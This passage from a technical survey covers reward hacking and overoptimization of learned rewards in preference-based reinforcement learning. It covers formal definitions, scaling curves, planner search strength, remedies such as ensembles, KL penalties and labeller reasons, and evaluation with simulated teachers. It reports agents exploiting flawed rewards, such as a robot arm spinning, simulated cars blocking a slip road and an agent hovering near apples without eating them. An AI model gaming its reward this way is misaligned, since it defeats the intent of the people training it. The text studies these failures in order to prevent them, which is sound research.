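The theory covers worst cases, showing that a policy can exploit errors in its learned reward even when held-out error is low, but not how likely this is. A neural network often generalises sensibly to behaviour it hasn't seen, and a training algorithm may never find the behaviour that the network overrates most. Only three of the nine frozen Atari rewards led to much worse play.

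### When a reward can be exploited at all

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a learned reward can be incomplete but harmless. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Raising one reward could then lower the other.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A substitute reward, or proxy, that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, because changing which rooms it cleans then cannot raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

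This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy prefers the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

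Practically every learned reward is hackable by this definition, so the definition can't tell a good reward model from a bad one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and proposes a threshold. The proxy first has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, a trusted policy from which training starts. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy then produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* writes the condition as

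$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π*_r̃ is the best policy for the proxy r̃, and J_r is the return under the true reward r.

The threshold is useful for deciding whether training was worth doing, but less suited to deciding when to stop. If the reference policy has a true return of 50, and training raises the return to 80 before it falls to 60, the final policy passes the test but has lost a quarter of its best performance to overoptimisation.

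### How true return rises and falls

The best measurements of this rise and fall come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones and tracked its score on the large one. With reinforcement learning, the score followed

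$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how differently two policies choose. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score rises to a peak of 1.36 at d = 2.7 and falls back to zero at d = 7.4. Larger reward models and more training data improved the outcome.

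Researchers had already seen true return rise and then fall in control tasks. Skalse and colleagues point to the Atari experiments with frozen rewards and to work by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote flawed rewards by hand and found hacking in five of nine settings. In these examples the true return often collapsed suddenly rather than gradually, possibly because the policy began using a new trick, such as spinning. A project that evaluates its policy only occasionally could miss the peak.

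Evidence that more data or a larger reward model delays the fall is much weaker in control. Tien and colleagues repeated their experiment with smaller sets of comparisons. Each cell gives test accuracy, then the true return of the policy trained on the learned reward:

| Comparisons | Reacher | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 93.9%, −13.3 | 89.1%, −153.0 | 86.9%, −56.6 |
| 7,140 | 96.2%, −11.9 | 96.0%, −45.4 | 91.8%, −68.0 |
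| 52,326 | 96.6%, −42.7 | 97.6%, −27.4 | 92.8%, −47.2 |

The reward models became more accurate with every increase in data, but true return improved steadily only on the feeding task. On Reacher, the most accurate reward model produced the worst policy.

Larger networks had mixed effects too. The researchers measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, which ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores differences that can't affect which policy is best. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the policy reached during optimisation (0.707 against 0.598).

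These results come from three runs per setting and fixed sets of comparisons, so they can't establish a general trend for control or a formula like the one for language models. They also cover only the policy at the end of training, so they don't show where true return peaked. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that more labels of the same kind or a bigger reward model will prevent overoptimisation in a control project. The next section covers methods that limit how far a policy, or a planner searching for high-scoring actions, can exploit the remaining errors.

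## Limiting exploitation of the learned reward

One way to limit exploitation is to optimise the learned reward less. The amount of optimisation is hard to control in reinforcement learning, because the policy changes over millions of steps. A planner is easier to study because a single setting determines how strongly it favours high-scoring actions. Bakshi and Bose (2026) varied that setting in *Goodhart in the Planner* and measured the effect on true return.

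### Searching harder against a learned reward

Their planner uses Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI). At every time step it does the following:

1. A cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour, proposes the next 20 actions.
2. The planner adds random noise to these actions to make 256 different plans.
3. It simulates each plan, and the reward model adds up the scores along the way.
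4. It averages the plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, executes the first action of the average and starts again.

A plan with learned return Ĵ gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{\hat J/\lambda}$$

The temperature λ sets how hard the planner searches. At λ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, a plan that scores one point more than another gets 1.4 times the weight. At λ = 0.01, which they call hard search, the planner in effect executes the top-scoring plan. The cloned policy serves as the reference policy because every plan is a variation on the actions it would have taken. The planner used the real simulator to predict where each plan would lead, so wrong predictions of the robot's motion could not explain a failure.

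The reward models for Half-Cheetah and Hopper each trained on 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons, which agreed with the true return on 73% of pairs for Half-Cheetah and 64% for Hopper. In three Meta-World tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. A simulated teacher labelled up to 2,000 pairs for each of these tasks, with 86% to 88% agreement. Bakshi and Bose labelled several hundred drawer and plate pairs themselves, without seeing the true returns.

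| True return | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

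Harder search lowered true return in every row. With human labels, the drawer opened in all 20 runs under gentle search and in none of 20 under hard search, while the cloned policy opened it every time without planning. The last column shows that the search method was mostly sound, except on Hopper, which often fell over even when planning on the true reward because a 20-step plan can look good just before a fall. The reward model therefore does not account for all of Hopper's decline.

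On the window-opening task, by contrast, hard search raised true return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. More labels also made hard search safe on the drawer task, where the return reached 948 with 2,000 labels. On the plate task, the return was still only 319 with 2,000 labels.

### Why accurate labels did not help

The reward model trained on human labels for the drawer task gave the worst results on that task, with the arm pulling about 10 cm short of the handle. Yet its held-out accuracy was 97%, the highest in the study, and the labels agreed with the true return on 97.6% of the pairs where the labeller chose a clip.

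The problem seems to come from the 55 of 300 pairs that the labeller could not rank. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the human answers with a perfect ranking of all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. But when they dropped the 55 pairs that the labeller could not rank, it never opened the drawer, even though the remaining pairs were ranked perfectly.

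This makes sense because the planner has to choose among 256 small variations on one movement, which are close in quality. Showing people only pairs that are easy to tell apart gives more reliable labels, as an earlier section explained, but it may leave out the information a planner needs most.

Held-out accuracy also did not predict how well a reward model ranked the planner's proposals. The model trained on 500 simulated drawer labels was 88% accurate, but its scores across those proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return. The correlation was 0.66 for Hopper, whose labels were the least accurate.

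### How far a planner can safely move

Bakshi and Bose derived a limit on how much a planner can lose by trusting such scores. Suppose there are N plans, and scale the weights w so that they average 1. The *learned gain* is how much the weighted average of the learned returns exceeds their plain average, and the *true gain* is the same quantity for true returns. If e is a plan's learned return minus its true return, and ē is the average of e over all plans, then

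$$\text{learned gain} - \text{true gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar e)$$

Subtracting ē changes nothing, because the terms w − 1 add up to zero. An error that is the same for every plan therefore does no harm. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an average of products can't exceed the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

$$|\text{learned gain} - \text{true gain}| \le \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}$$

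Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the error across the plans, and s measures how far the planner is from weighting all plans equally. If the planner divides the weight evenly among the best k plans, s is √(N/k − 1).

Suppose the 256 learned returns follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, and the errors have a spread of 0.3:

| Plans used | Distance moved | Learned gain | Possible error | Guaranteed gain |
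|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 | −2.0 |
| Best 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Best 128 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.5 |
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with an error spread of only 0.3, a reward model can score 255 of 256 plans correctly and overrate the other by 4.8. If that plan gets the highest score, hard search will execute it. Averaging the 16 highest-scoring plans reduces the effect of this error.

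Simulating more plans makes this worse. With 1,024 plans, the best learned gain rises only to about 3.2, while the distance doubles to 32 and the guaranteed gain falls to −6.4. If the errors vary at least as much as the scores, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain, so it is safest not to search.

For a known error spread σ, the best guarantee comes from weights that rise in a straight line above a cutoff c:

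$$w = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat J - c}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \lambda s = \sigma$$

The second equation sets the temperature, and the planner can check it from its own weights.

This rule guards against the worst case, which is rare. Bakshi and Bose tested it at 2,042 states, using the actual error spread. It never reduced true plan return, and its average gain was between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations of that return, depending on the setting. Hard search with the ordinary weights gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. The robot arm replans 150 times per episode, so it has many chances to reach such a state. The guarantee also covers only the choice among plans at one state, not the loss from the added noise or what happens after the 20 simulated steps.

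The same experiments provide something that had been missing for control, a measured curve of how true return changes with the strength of optimisation. On each task, it roughly followed

$$\text{change in true return} = a\,d - b\,d^2$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, as in the language-model curves of Gao and colleagues. On the two walking robots, true return rose at first, peaking at a distance of about 1. On the drawer and the plate, with 500 labels, it fell from the start, so there was no safe amount of search to find.

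### Which remedies helped

A pessimistic ensemble scores a plan with several reward models and subtracts their disagreement from their average. If five models give one plan an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 4, it counts as 6 and loses to a plan with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had tried cautious use of ensembles on language models. Bakshi and Bose compared it with several other remedies:

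| True return | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, no remedy | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Pessimistic ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Straight-line weights, ensemble average | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Straight-line weights, automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
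| Temperature calibrated on 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Pessimism worked well only on the drawer task with simulated labels, where hard search had sent the arm to a part of the workspace that never appeared in the labelled clips, and the reward models disagreed about the reward there. In the other cases, the models mostly made the same mistakes, as expected of models trained on the same labels. Across the study, their disagreement underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

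The calibrated planner estimates the error spread from data instead. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposed plans, and c is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the same order. Assuming bell-shaped returns, the correlation and the error spread are

$$\hat\rho = \sin\big(\pi(c - \tfrac12)\big), \qquad \sigma = \sigma_{\text{scores}}\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$$

If the reward model orders 65 pairs correctly, the estimated correlation is 0.45 and the error spread is 89% of the score spread, so the planner hardly searches. Reducing the error spread to 30% of the score spread, as in the worked example, would take about 90 correct pairs. With 50 or fewer correct pairs, the planner does not search at all.

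With this rule, the arm succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate. With 500 simulated labels, it earned 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and 86% on the plate. That makes the rule the safest remedy in the study, but running the cloned policy without planning would have done better on both tasks. Calibration beat the cloned policy only on Hopper, and on the window task it lost some of the benefit of searching.

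The rankings in that test came from the true return, which a real project doesn't have. When one of the two researchers ranked the 100 pairs instead, and the reward model was trained on that researcher's labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10. Both called about 70% of the pairs ties, which makes the reward model look better than it is, because only the easy pairs remain. A statistical correction for the ties restored the first researcher's result to 10 out of 10. The calibration pairs should be ranked by someone who did not label the training data, because a labeller's own rankings can't reveal a mistake that the reward model learned from that person's labels.

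Labelling the planner's own behaviour was the most useful remedy. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 drawer comparisons, let the planner act on it, and had the simulated teacher compare 250 pairs of clips of the planner's behaviour. Hard search then scored 834, against 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data. Adding the pessimistic ensemble raised this to 975, which finally beat the cloned policy. Labelling the planner's behaviour helps for the same reason as labelling an agent's current behaviour during policy training.

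The effect persisted without perfect simulation or direct access to the robot's state. With a learned model of the dynamics, harder search lowered the return on Half-Cheetah from 377 to 255. With a reward model that scored camera images, the drawer opened in 1 of 10 runs. With 500 comparisons, picking the best of 16 noisy actions on the drawer task also did worse than taking one of them at random, with a return of 530 against 755. A planner inspired by UBP2, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, scored only 68 on the plate task.

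Bakshi and Bose point out that they ran every experiment in simulation with small networks, that the human labels for the arm came from two people and covered two tasks, and that most figures average only ten runs. They also found little or no effect on a button-pressing task, and list two robot-hand tasks among the cases that limit their conclusions. The collapse on the drawer task is too large to be noise, but the ranking of the remedies could well change on other robots.

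### Staying close to a trusted policy

In reinforcement learning, the usual counterpart to gentle search is a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The training algorithm maximises

$$\hat r(s,a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the policy takes an action half the time and the reference policy takes it 1% of the time, the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 3.9, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.39. The action's reward must exceed that of the alternatives by at least this much. MPPI with exponential weights solves the same kind of problem, with the temperature λ corresponding to β and the noisy plans to the reference policy.

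In control, comparing actions can miss important differences between two policies. A slight change in steering at each step keeps every action close to the reference policy's but may still take a car off the road. *Correlated Proxies* therefore penalises differences in the states the policies visit, and often gets better results.

Any such penalty depends on a good reference policy, because it keeps the new policy close to the reference policy's faults as well as its strengths. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* studies what to do when the reference is mediocre. In one task, self-driving cars trained on a hand-written reward for average speed learn to block a motorway slip road so that nobody can merge. The other tasks are setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and watering tomatoes in a grid world.

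The paper's method uses the reference policy as a source of comparisons instead of a limit. A labeller compares whole trajectories from the current policy with trajectories from the reference, and a network learns a correction g to the hand-written reward:

$$\hat r = r_{\text{written}} + g$$

When the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction g can fit the data equally well by raising the reward for the better trajectory or lowering it for the worse one. The loss favours lowering it, on the assumption that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by rewarding something too much. Without this bias, the correction also rewarded the reference policy's mistakes.

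In all four tasks, the final policies matched or beat every alternative, including training on the written reward with a penalty. They also outperformed the reference policy, so comparing against a mediocre policy can be useful even when imitating it is not. These results come from three runs per task with simulated labellers. The repaired reward was still not safe to optimise indefinitely. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance in the insulin task eventually deteriorated.

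### Discounting uncertain values

Pessimism subtracts uncertainty from a score. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by it instead. For each action, the agent calculates

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here μ is the average value that an ensemble assigns to the action, σₘ is the disagreement within the ensemble, and σₕ is the disagreement among the people who scored the action. The constants λ, α and β set how much these uncertainties lower the score. With λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action with μ = 8, σₘ = 1 and σₕ = 2 scores 8/4 = 2. An action with μ = 5 and both uncertainties at 0.5 scores 5/2 = 2.5, so the agent picks it despite its lower average value because that value is less uncertain.

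In a small grid world with a tempting trap, an ordinary agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode late in training, while an agent that discounted uncertain values almost never entered it. Estimating the uncertainties without using them to choose actions helped little, as the agent still entered the trap 13.5 times. Using only the ensemble's disagreement resulted in 4 visits, and using only the annotators' disagreement resulted in 9.

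The trap was easy to recognise in this test because the annotators were three programs, and Singha designed one to score the trap erratically and another to rate it as moderately attractive. Their disagreement therefore marked the place to avoid. Real labellers who are all misled by the same camera angle would agree with each other, so disagreement would not reveal the problem.

The results on simulated walkers are harder to interpret. On one walker, standard agents reached returns around 350, while the new method stayed near 110. Singha counts this as success because a separate policy penalised for jerky movement earned about 108. But the returns alone don't show whether the higher-scoring agents were exploiting the simulator or walking faster.

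When values are negative, the formula can also favour a worse and more uncertain action. For example, −8 divided by 4 is −2, which beats −5 divided by 2, or −2.5. Singha's proofs assume positive values, but normalising rewards to a mean of zero makes negative values common. Adding a constant to make the values positive, or switching to subtraction, would avoid this problem.

### Asking labellers for a reason

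Uncertainty is little help when every model in an ensemble has learned the same misleading feature, such as the joint speed that caused the failure on Reacher. A labeller could resolve the ambiguity by explaining why they preferred one clip to the other. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a simulated arm that should handle the larger of two cubes. In the training clips for each task, the larger cube was always the same colour.

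Suppose the task is to pick up the larger of two cubes, and a reward model gives 1 point for choosing the large cube and 3 points for choosing the red one. The model ranks every training pair correctly because the large cube is always red. If the colours are swapped, the large cube scores 1 and the small red cube scores 3, so the model prefers the wrong cube.

Hwang and colleagues attach a sentence such as "the cube is larger" to the comparison. A language model turns the sentence into a vector ψ, and the reward model turns the clip into a vector φ. The method splits φ into the part that points along ψ and the remainder:

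$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Each part contributes to the reward. Training requires the first part to explain the labeller's choice. The stricter version of the method also pushes the second part's contributions to be equal for both clips. In the example, this would shrink the 3 points for colour towards zero.

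After the colour swap, a standard reward model trained on camera images chose correctly in only 17% of picking comparisons, which means it was mostly following colour. Training with reasons and a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, raised accuracy to 71%. Training with reasons and four tasks raised it to 96%. The variety of tasks contributed to this improvement, since training on four tasks without reasons gave 53%.

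Labellers may not need to explain every answer. In a version that used the simulator's state instead of images, a model given reasons for a quarter of the pairs was 78% accurate after the swap, compared with 54% for the standard model, which was given none. However, programs produced all the preferences and reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason always named the feature that mattered. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

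Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had people pick the better route in each of 350 pairs and tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model was trained to predict both the choices and the reasons. Adding its output to an ordinary task reward raised the share of trips that reached the goal without a collision from 67.5% to 77.5%. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the preferences.

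### Asking about behaviour before the agent tries it

All of these methods act after the reward model has made its mistakes. It is also possible to look for the mistakes first. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which generates imaginary behaviour and asks people about it. It first learns a model of the environment, then searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

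$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

The second term keeps the trajectory realistic, since p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the learned model. For the first term, the program uses four goals in turn: high predicted reward, low predicted reward, high disagreement between reward models, and novelty. The search for high predicted reward is a deliberate attempt to exploit the reward model. If it produces bad behaviour, the person labels it as such, and the next reward model no longer gives it a high reward. People can also see what the reward model would encourage before a robot acts on it.

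In a simple navigation task, ReQueST's agent never entered the trap, while agents trained on clips of real behaviour entered it 75% of the time. A large difference was to be expected, because Reddy and colleagues set up the task so that agents rarely came near the trap in training but started close to it in the test. The simulated users labelled each step as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing clips, although Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could work too.

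*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with real people. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off. Twenty contractors explored the platform for a total of 160 hours to provide data for the learned simulator. Judging the clips it generated took only another 10 hours. The judges rated every moment of each clip by drawing a curve over it, first for 500 random clips and then for 200 that the program had optimised for high or low predicted reward.

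The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent collected all three but fell off more than 900 times while learning. Across versions of the task, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all caused by contractors' mistakes.

Even here, the labels could be exploited. The judges gave the agent higher scores the closer it was to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one and never eat it. Rahtz and colleagues noticed this and added a hand-written bonus that applied when an apple suddenly disappeared from view.

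Their method also needs people who can explore safely and recognise danger. It works best when danger can be seen in advance, such as the edge of a platform. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so the data may contain no near misses to learn from. The learned simulator was the most time-consuming part, taking 16 times as long as the judging. A project that already has a good simulator could skip this step and still search the simulator for behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

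### Whether repeated rounds solve the problem

The basic loop already contains a remedy for exploitation, since people compare new clips after each round of optimisation. The most systematic test of this remedy uses language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training the policy. They used a much larger reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward.

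Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared. In the first round, the true score dropped below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

Two choices made the most difference. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample, and restarting each round from the original policy was more reliable than continuing from the previous round's policy. Policies that overoptimised in the first two rounds and were then trained further did not recover, partly because they had stopped varying their answers. Averaging the reward models from different rounds had no clear benefit over using the newest one.

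The 2017 Atari experiments did not keep all comparisons, but the advice to do so should carry over to control, at least when the reward model is large enough to fit both old and new behaviour. Restarting the policy each round is harder to recommend because a robot may need many hours to relearn how to walk, whereas a language model starts each round already able to write. A reasonable compromise is to save a copy of the policy before each round and go back to it if the new one exploits the learned reward.

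Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about repeating the loop, suggesting that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. Wolf and colleagues' experiment can't test this for human labellers, because it replaced them with a model that was correct by definition. More rounds would not have corrected the labellers who mistook a hovering hand for a grasp, so a project with misled labellers should change what it shows them before running another round.

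## Measuring whether each round improves the agent

Each round of the loop uses labels and training time, so developers need to know whether the newest policy is better than the previous one. Learned return doesn't show this, because it rises both when the agent improves and when it exploits the reward model. Researchers mostly test their methods on tasks with a known reward, which they hide from the agent and use only to measure its performance. Developers without such a reward have to count successes or ask people to judge the agent's behaviour.

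### Hiding a known reward

The standard experiment runs as follows:

1. Choose a task with a known reward, such as making a simulated robot walk, and withhold the reward from the agent.
2. Let a simulated teacher answer the queries from that reward.
3. Train the agent in the usual loop.
4. At regular intervals, run the current policy for several episodes and record its true return.
5. Repeat with several label budgets and several random seeds, which set the networks' starting weights and the other random choices in training.

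Researchers then plot true return against environment steps and against the number of comparisons. Methods can rank differently on the two graphs. Suppose one method reaches a return of 800 after 1 million steps and 2,000 comparisons, and another reaches it after 4 million steps and 500 comparisons. The first is better for a real robot that wears out, and the second for a fast simulator with expensive labellers.

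Varying the number of labels also lets researchers compare human and simulated labels. For their robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated labels, and one agent per task with 700 human labels. If the agent with 700 human labels learns about as well as the agents with 350 simulated labels, a human label is worth about half a simulated one. Agents with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The team suspected that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward. Performance from training on the true reward is therefore a reference point that a method can exceed.

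These experiments tend to overstate how well the methods work, because researchers can use the true reward to choose the settings, which a project without one can't do. For example, Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each task in their B-Pref benchmark.

### Putting returns on a common scale

A return of 720 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Lee and colleagues therefore divide by the return of an agent trained on the true reward:

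$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return with preferences}}{\text{average true return with the true reward}}$$

If the agent trained on preferences earns 720 and an agent trained on the task's true reward earns 900, the normalised return is 0.80. Both agents should use the same learning algorithm and the same amount of experience. Lee and colleagues also gave both agents the same exploration phase, so that the ratio would not reflect the benefit of exploration. For robot-arm tasks, they report the success rate instead.

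The ratio breaks down when returns are negative. The Reacher arm that learned to spin had a true return of −42.7, against −5.6 for the arm trained on the true reward. Dividing one by the other gives 7.6, which looks like a triumph. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, a collection of data sets with crowd-sourced labels, use a scale that avoids this problem:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}$$

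This scale also removes credit for what an untrained agent would earn. If a random policy earns 300 and an expert 900, a return of 720 scores 70. By contrast, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* assigns a score of 1 to the best return that any of its own methods achieved. Adding a stronger method would lower all the other scores, so they can't be compared with scores from another paper.

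Runs with different seeds can end very differently. Suppose ten runs have these normalised returns:

0.05, 0.10, 0.72, 0.76, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.90, 0.95

The mean is 0.67, although no run came close to that. The interquartile mean, which B-Pref uses, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. With ten runs, the usual software drops two at each end, and the remaining six average 0.79. This describes a typical run better than the mean does, and it changes less when someone repeats the experiment. But it leaves out the two runs that failed. The worst runs also matter to anyone who can train only one or two policies.

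### Simulating a labeller's mistakes

A teacher that always picks the clip with the higher true return is unrealistically good. Lee and colleagues therefore built teachers with different faults around a version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta S(A)}}{e^{\beta S(A)} + e^{\beta S(B)}}, \qquad S(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

Here r is the true reward and H is the number of steps in the clip. The constant β sets how consistently the teacher prefers the better clip, and a γ below 1 gives less weight to early steps. After choosing a clip, the teacher reverses its answer with probability ε.

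| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the higher total |
| Noisy | β = 1 | Often wrong on close pairs, seldom on clear ones |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of answers, however clear the pair |
| Skipping | Threshold on both totals | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Tying | Threshold on the difference | Calls similar totals a tie |
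| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

The noisy teacher picks the better clip 73% of the time when the two clips' totals differ by 1, and 99% of the time when they differ by 5. *Residual Reward Models* points out that the mistaken teacher is a different kind of test because it also makes errors on easy pairs, so no reward function can explain all its labels.

For the short-sighted teacher, the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half the total weight. The skipping and tying thresholds are each 10% of what the current policy earns in an average clip, so they rise as the agent improves. If the policy earns 600 over 1,000 steps, it averages 30 per 50-step clip, so the tying teacher declares a tie when two clips' totals differ by less than 3.

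Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and their rebuilt version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from the oracle and from the teachers that skipped comparisons or declared ties, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. On the four-legged walker, the skipping and tying teachers gave better results than the oracle. Ties probably helped because they mark small differences, which an oracle's labels never do.

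Researchers still use these teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapts the same five faults to a labeller who calls single clips good or bad. But Lee and colleagues gave each teacher only one fault at a time, and a real labeller is unlikely to have just one. The teachers also read the true reward directly, so a camera angle can't fool them as it might a real labeller.

### Results with wrong labels since 2025

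Newer papers report much better results. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that select reliable labels for one another, and adds a few expert demonstrations. On Meta-World tasks, it reached high success rates with up to 40% of the labels wrong. The demonstrations contain no label errors, so part of this robustness comes from them. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reversed up to 20% of 2,000 labels on four tasks with a four-legged robot. Returns fell gradually and stayed above those of the competing methods. This method learns from stored experience, so the test didn't cover agents whose own behaviour determines the next queries.

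*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* gives reason to be less optimistic. It tests RIME, the method that filters out labels its reward model finds very unlikely, with errors that follow a pattern. The table shows average true returns for a running cheetah over five runs:

| Which labels are wrong | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
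| Pairs of similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs where the reward model is least certain | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Pairs that combine similarity and uncertainty | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

The third row is hard for RIME because its filter lets wrong labels through when the model puts the probability of each answer near 50%, as a wrong label then hardly contradicts the model's prediction. The standard deviations are mostly between 60 and 220, so only the large gaps at 30% and 40% are convincing. The pattern also depends on the task, since errors on uncertain pairs did no more damage than random errors on a two-legged walker.

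Even the results with random errors were worse than expected. The RIME paper reported a return of 741 for a walker with 30% of labels reversed, but the 2026 study followed the same setup and got 363. The standard deviation was 177, so variation between seeds can't easily explain the whole gap. A difference in some unreported setting is as likely an explanation as a flaw in the method.

The study also ran three methods that do not filter labels. At least one of them matched or beat RIME in 94% of the cheetah tests, 63% of the two-legged walker tests and 56% of the four-legged walker tests. SURF, which uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, often did worst on the cheetah, probably because it multiplied the teacher's errors. A project that expects bad labels should therefore test a filter against plain PEBBLE before relying on it.

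The error rate of preference labels is a poor guide to how much the errors harm the agent. In the same study, a small vision-language model compared pairs of images of a pole balancing on a cart and got 46% of them wrong. The agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201, while an agent trained with the same share of random errors reached −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where the answer hardly mattered. A larger model got only 7% wrong, but its agent did worse than one trained with 7% random errors (−158 against −22). The larger models had one run each, so this difference may be chance. Even so, a simulated teacher with the same error rate as people may not reproduce the effect of their errors.

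### Comparing simulated teachers with people

Human labels in the 2017 robotics tasks ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to more useful than them on the Ant task. An author gave the labels for two of the eight tasks, Reacher and Half-Cheetah, so those two results don't show how useful contractors' labels would have been.

In the 2018 Atari experiments, where human labels did clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, they did better than simulated ones only on Beamrider, probably because labellers gave credit for promising play. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* lists four possible causes of poor results with human labels:

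- The reward model doesn't fit the labels.
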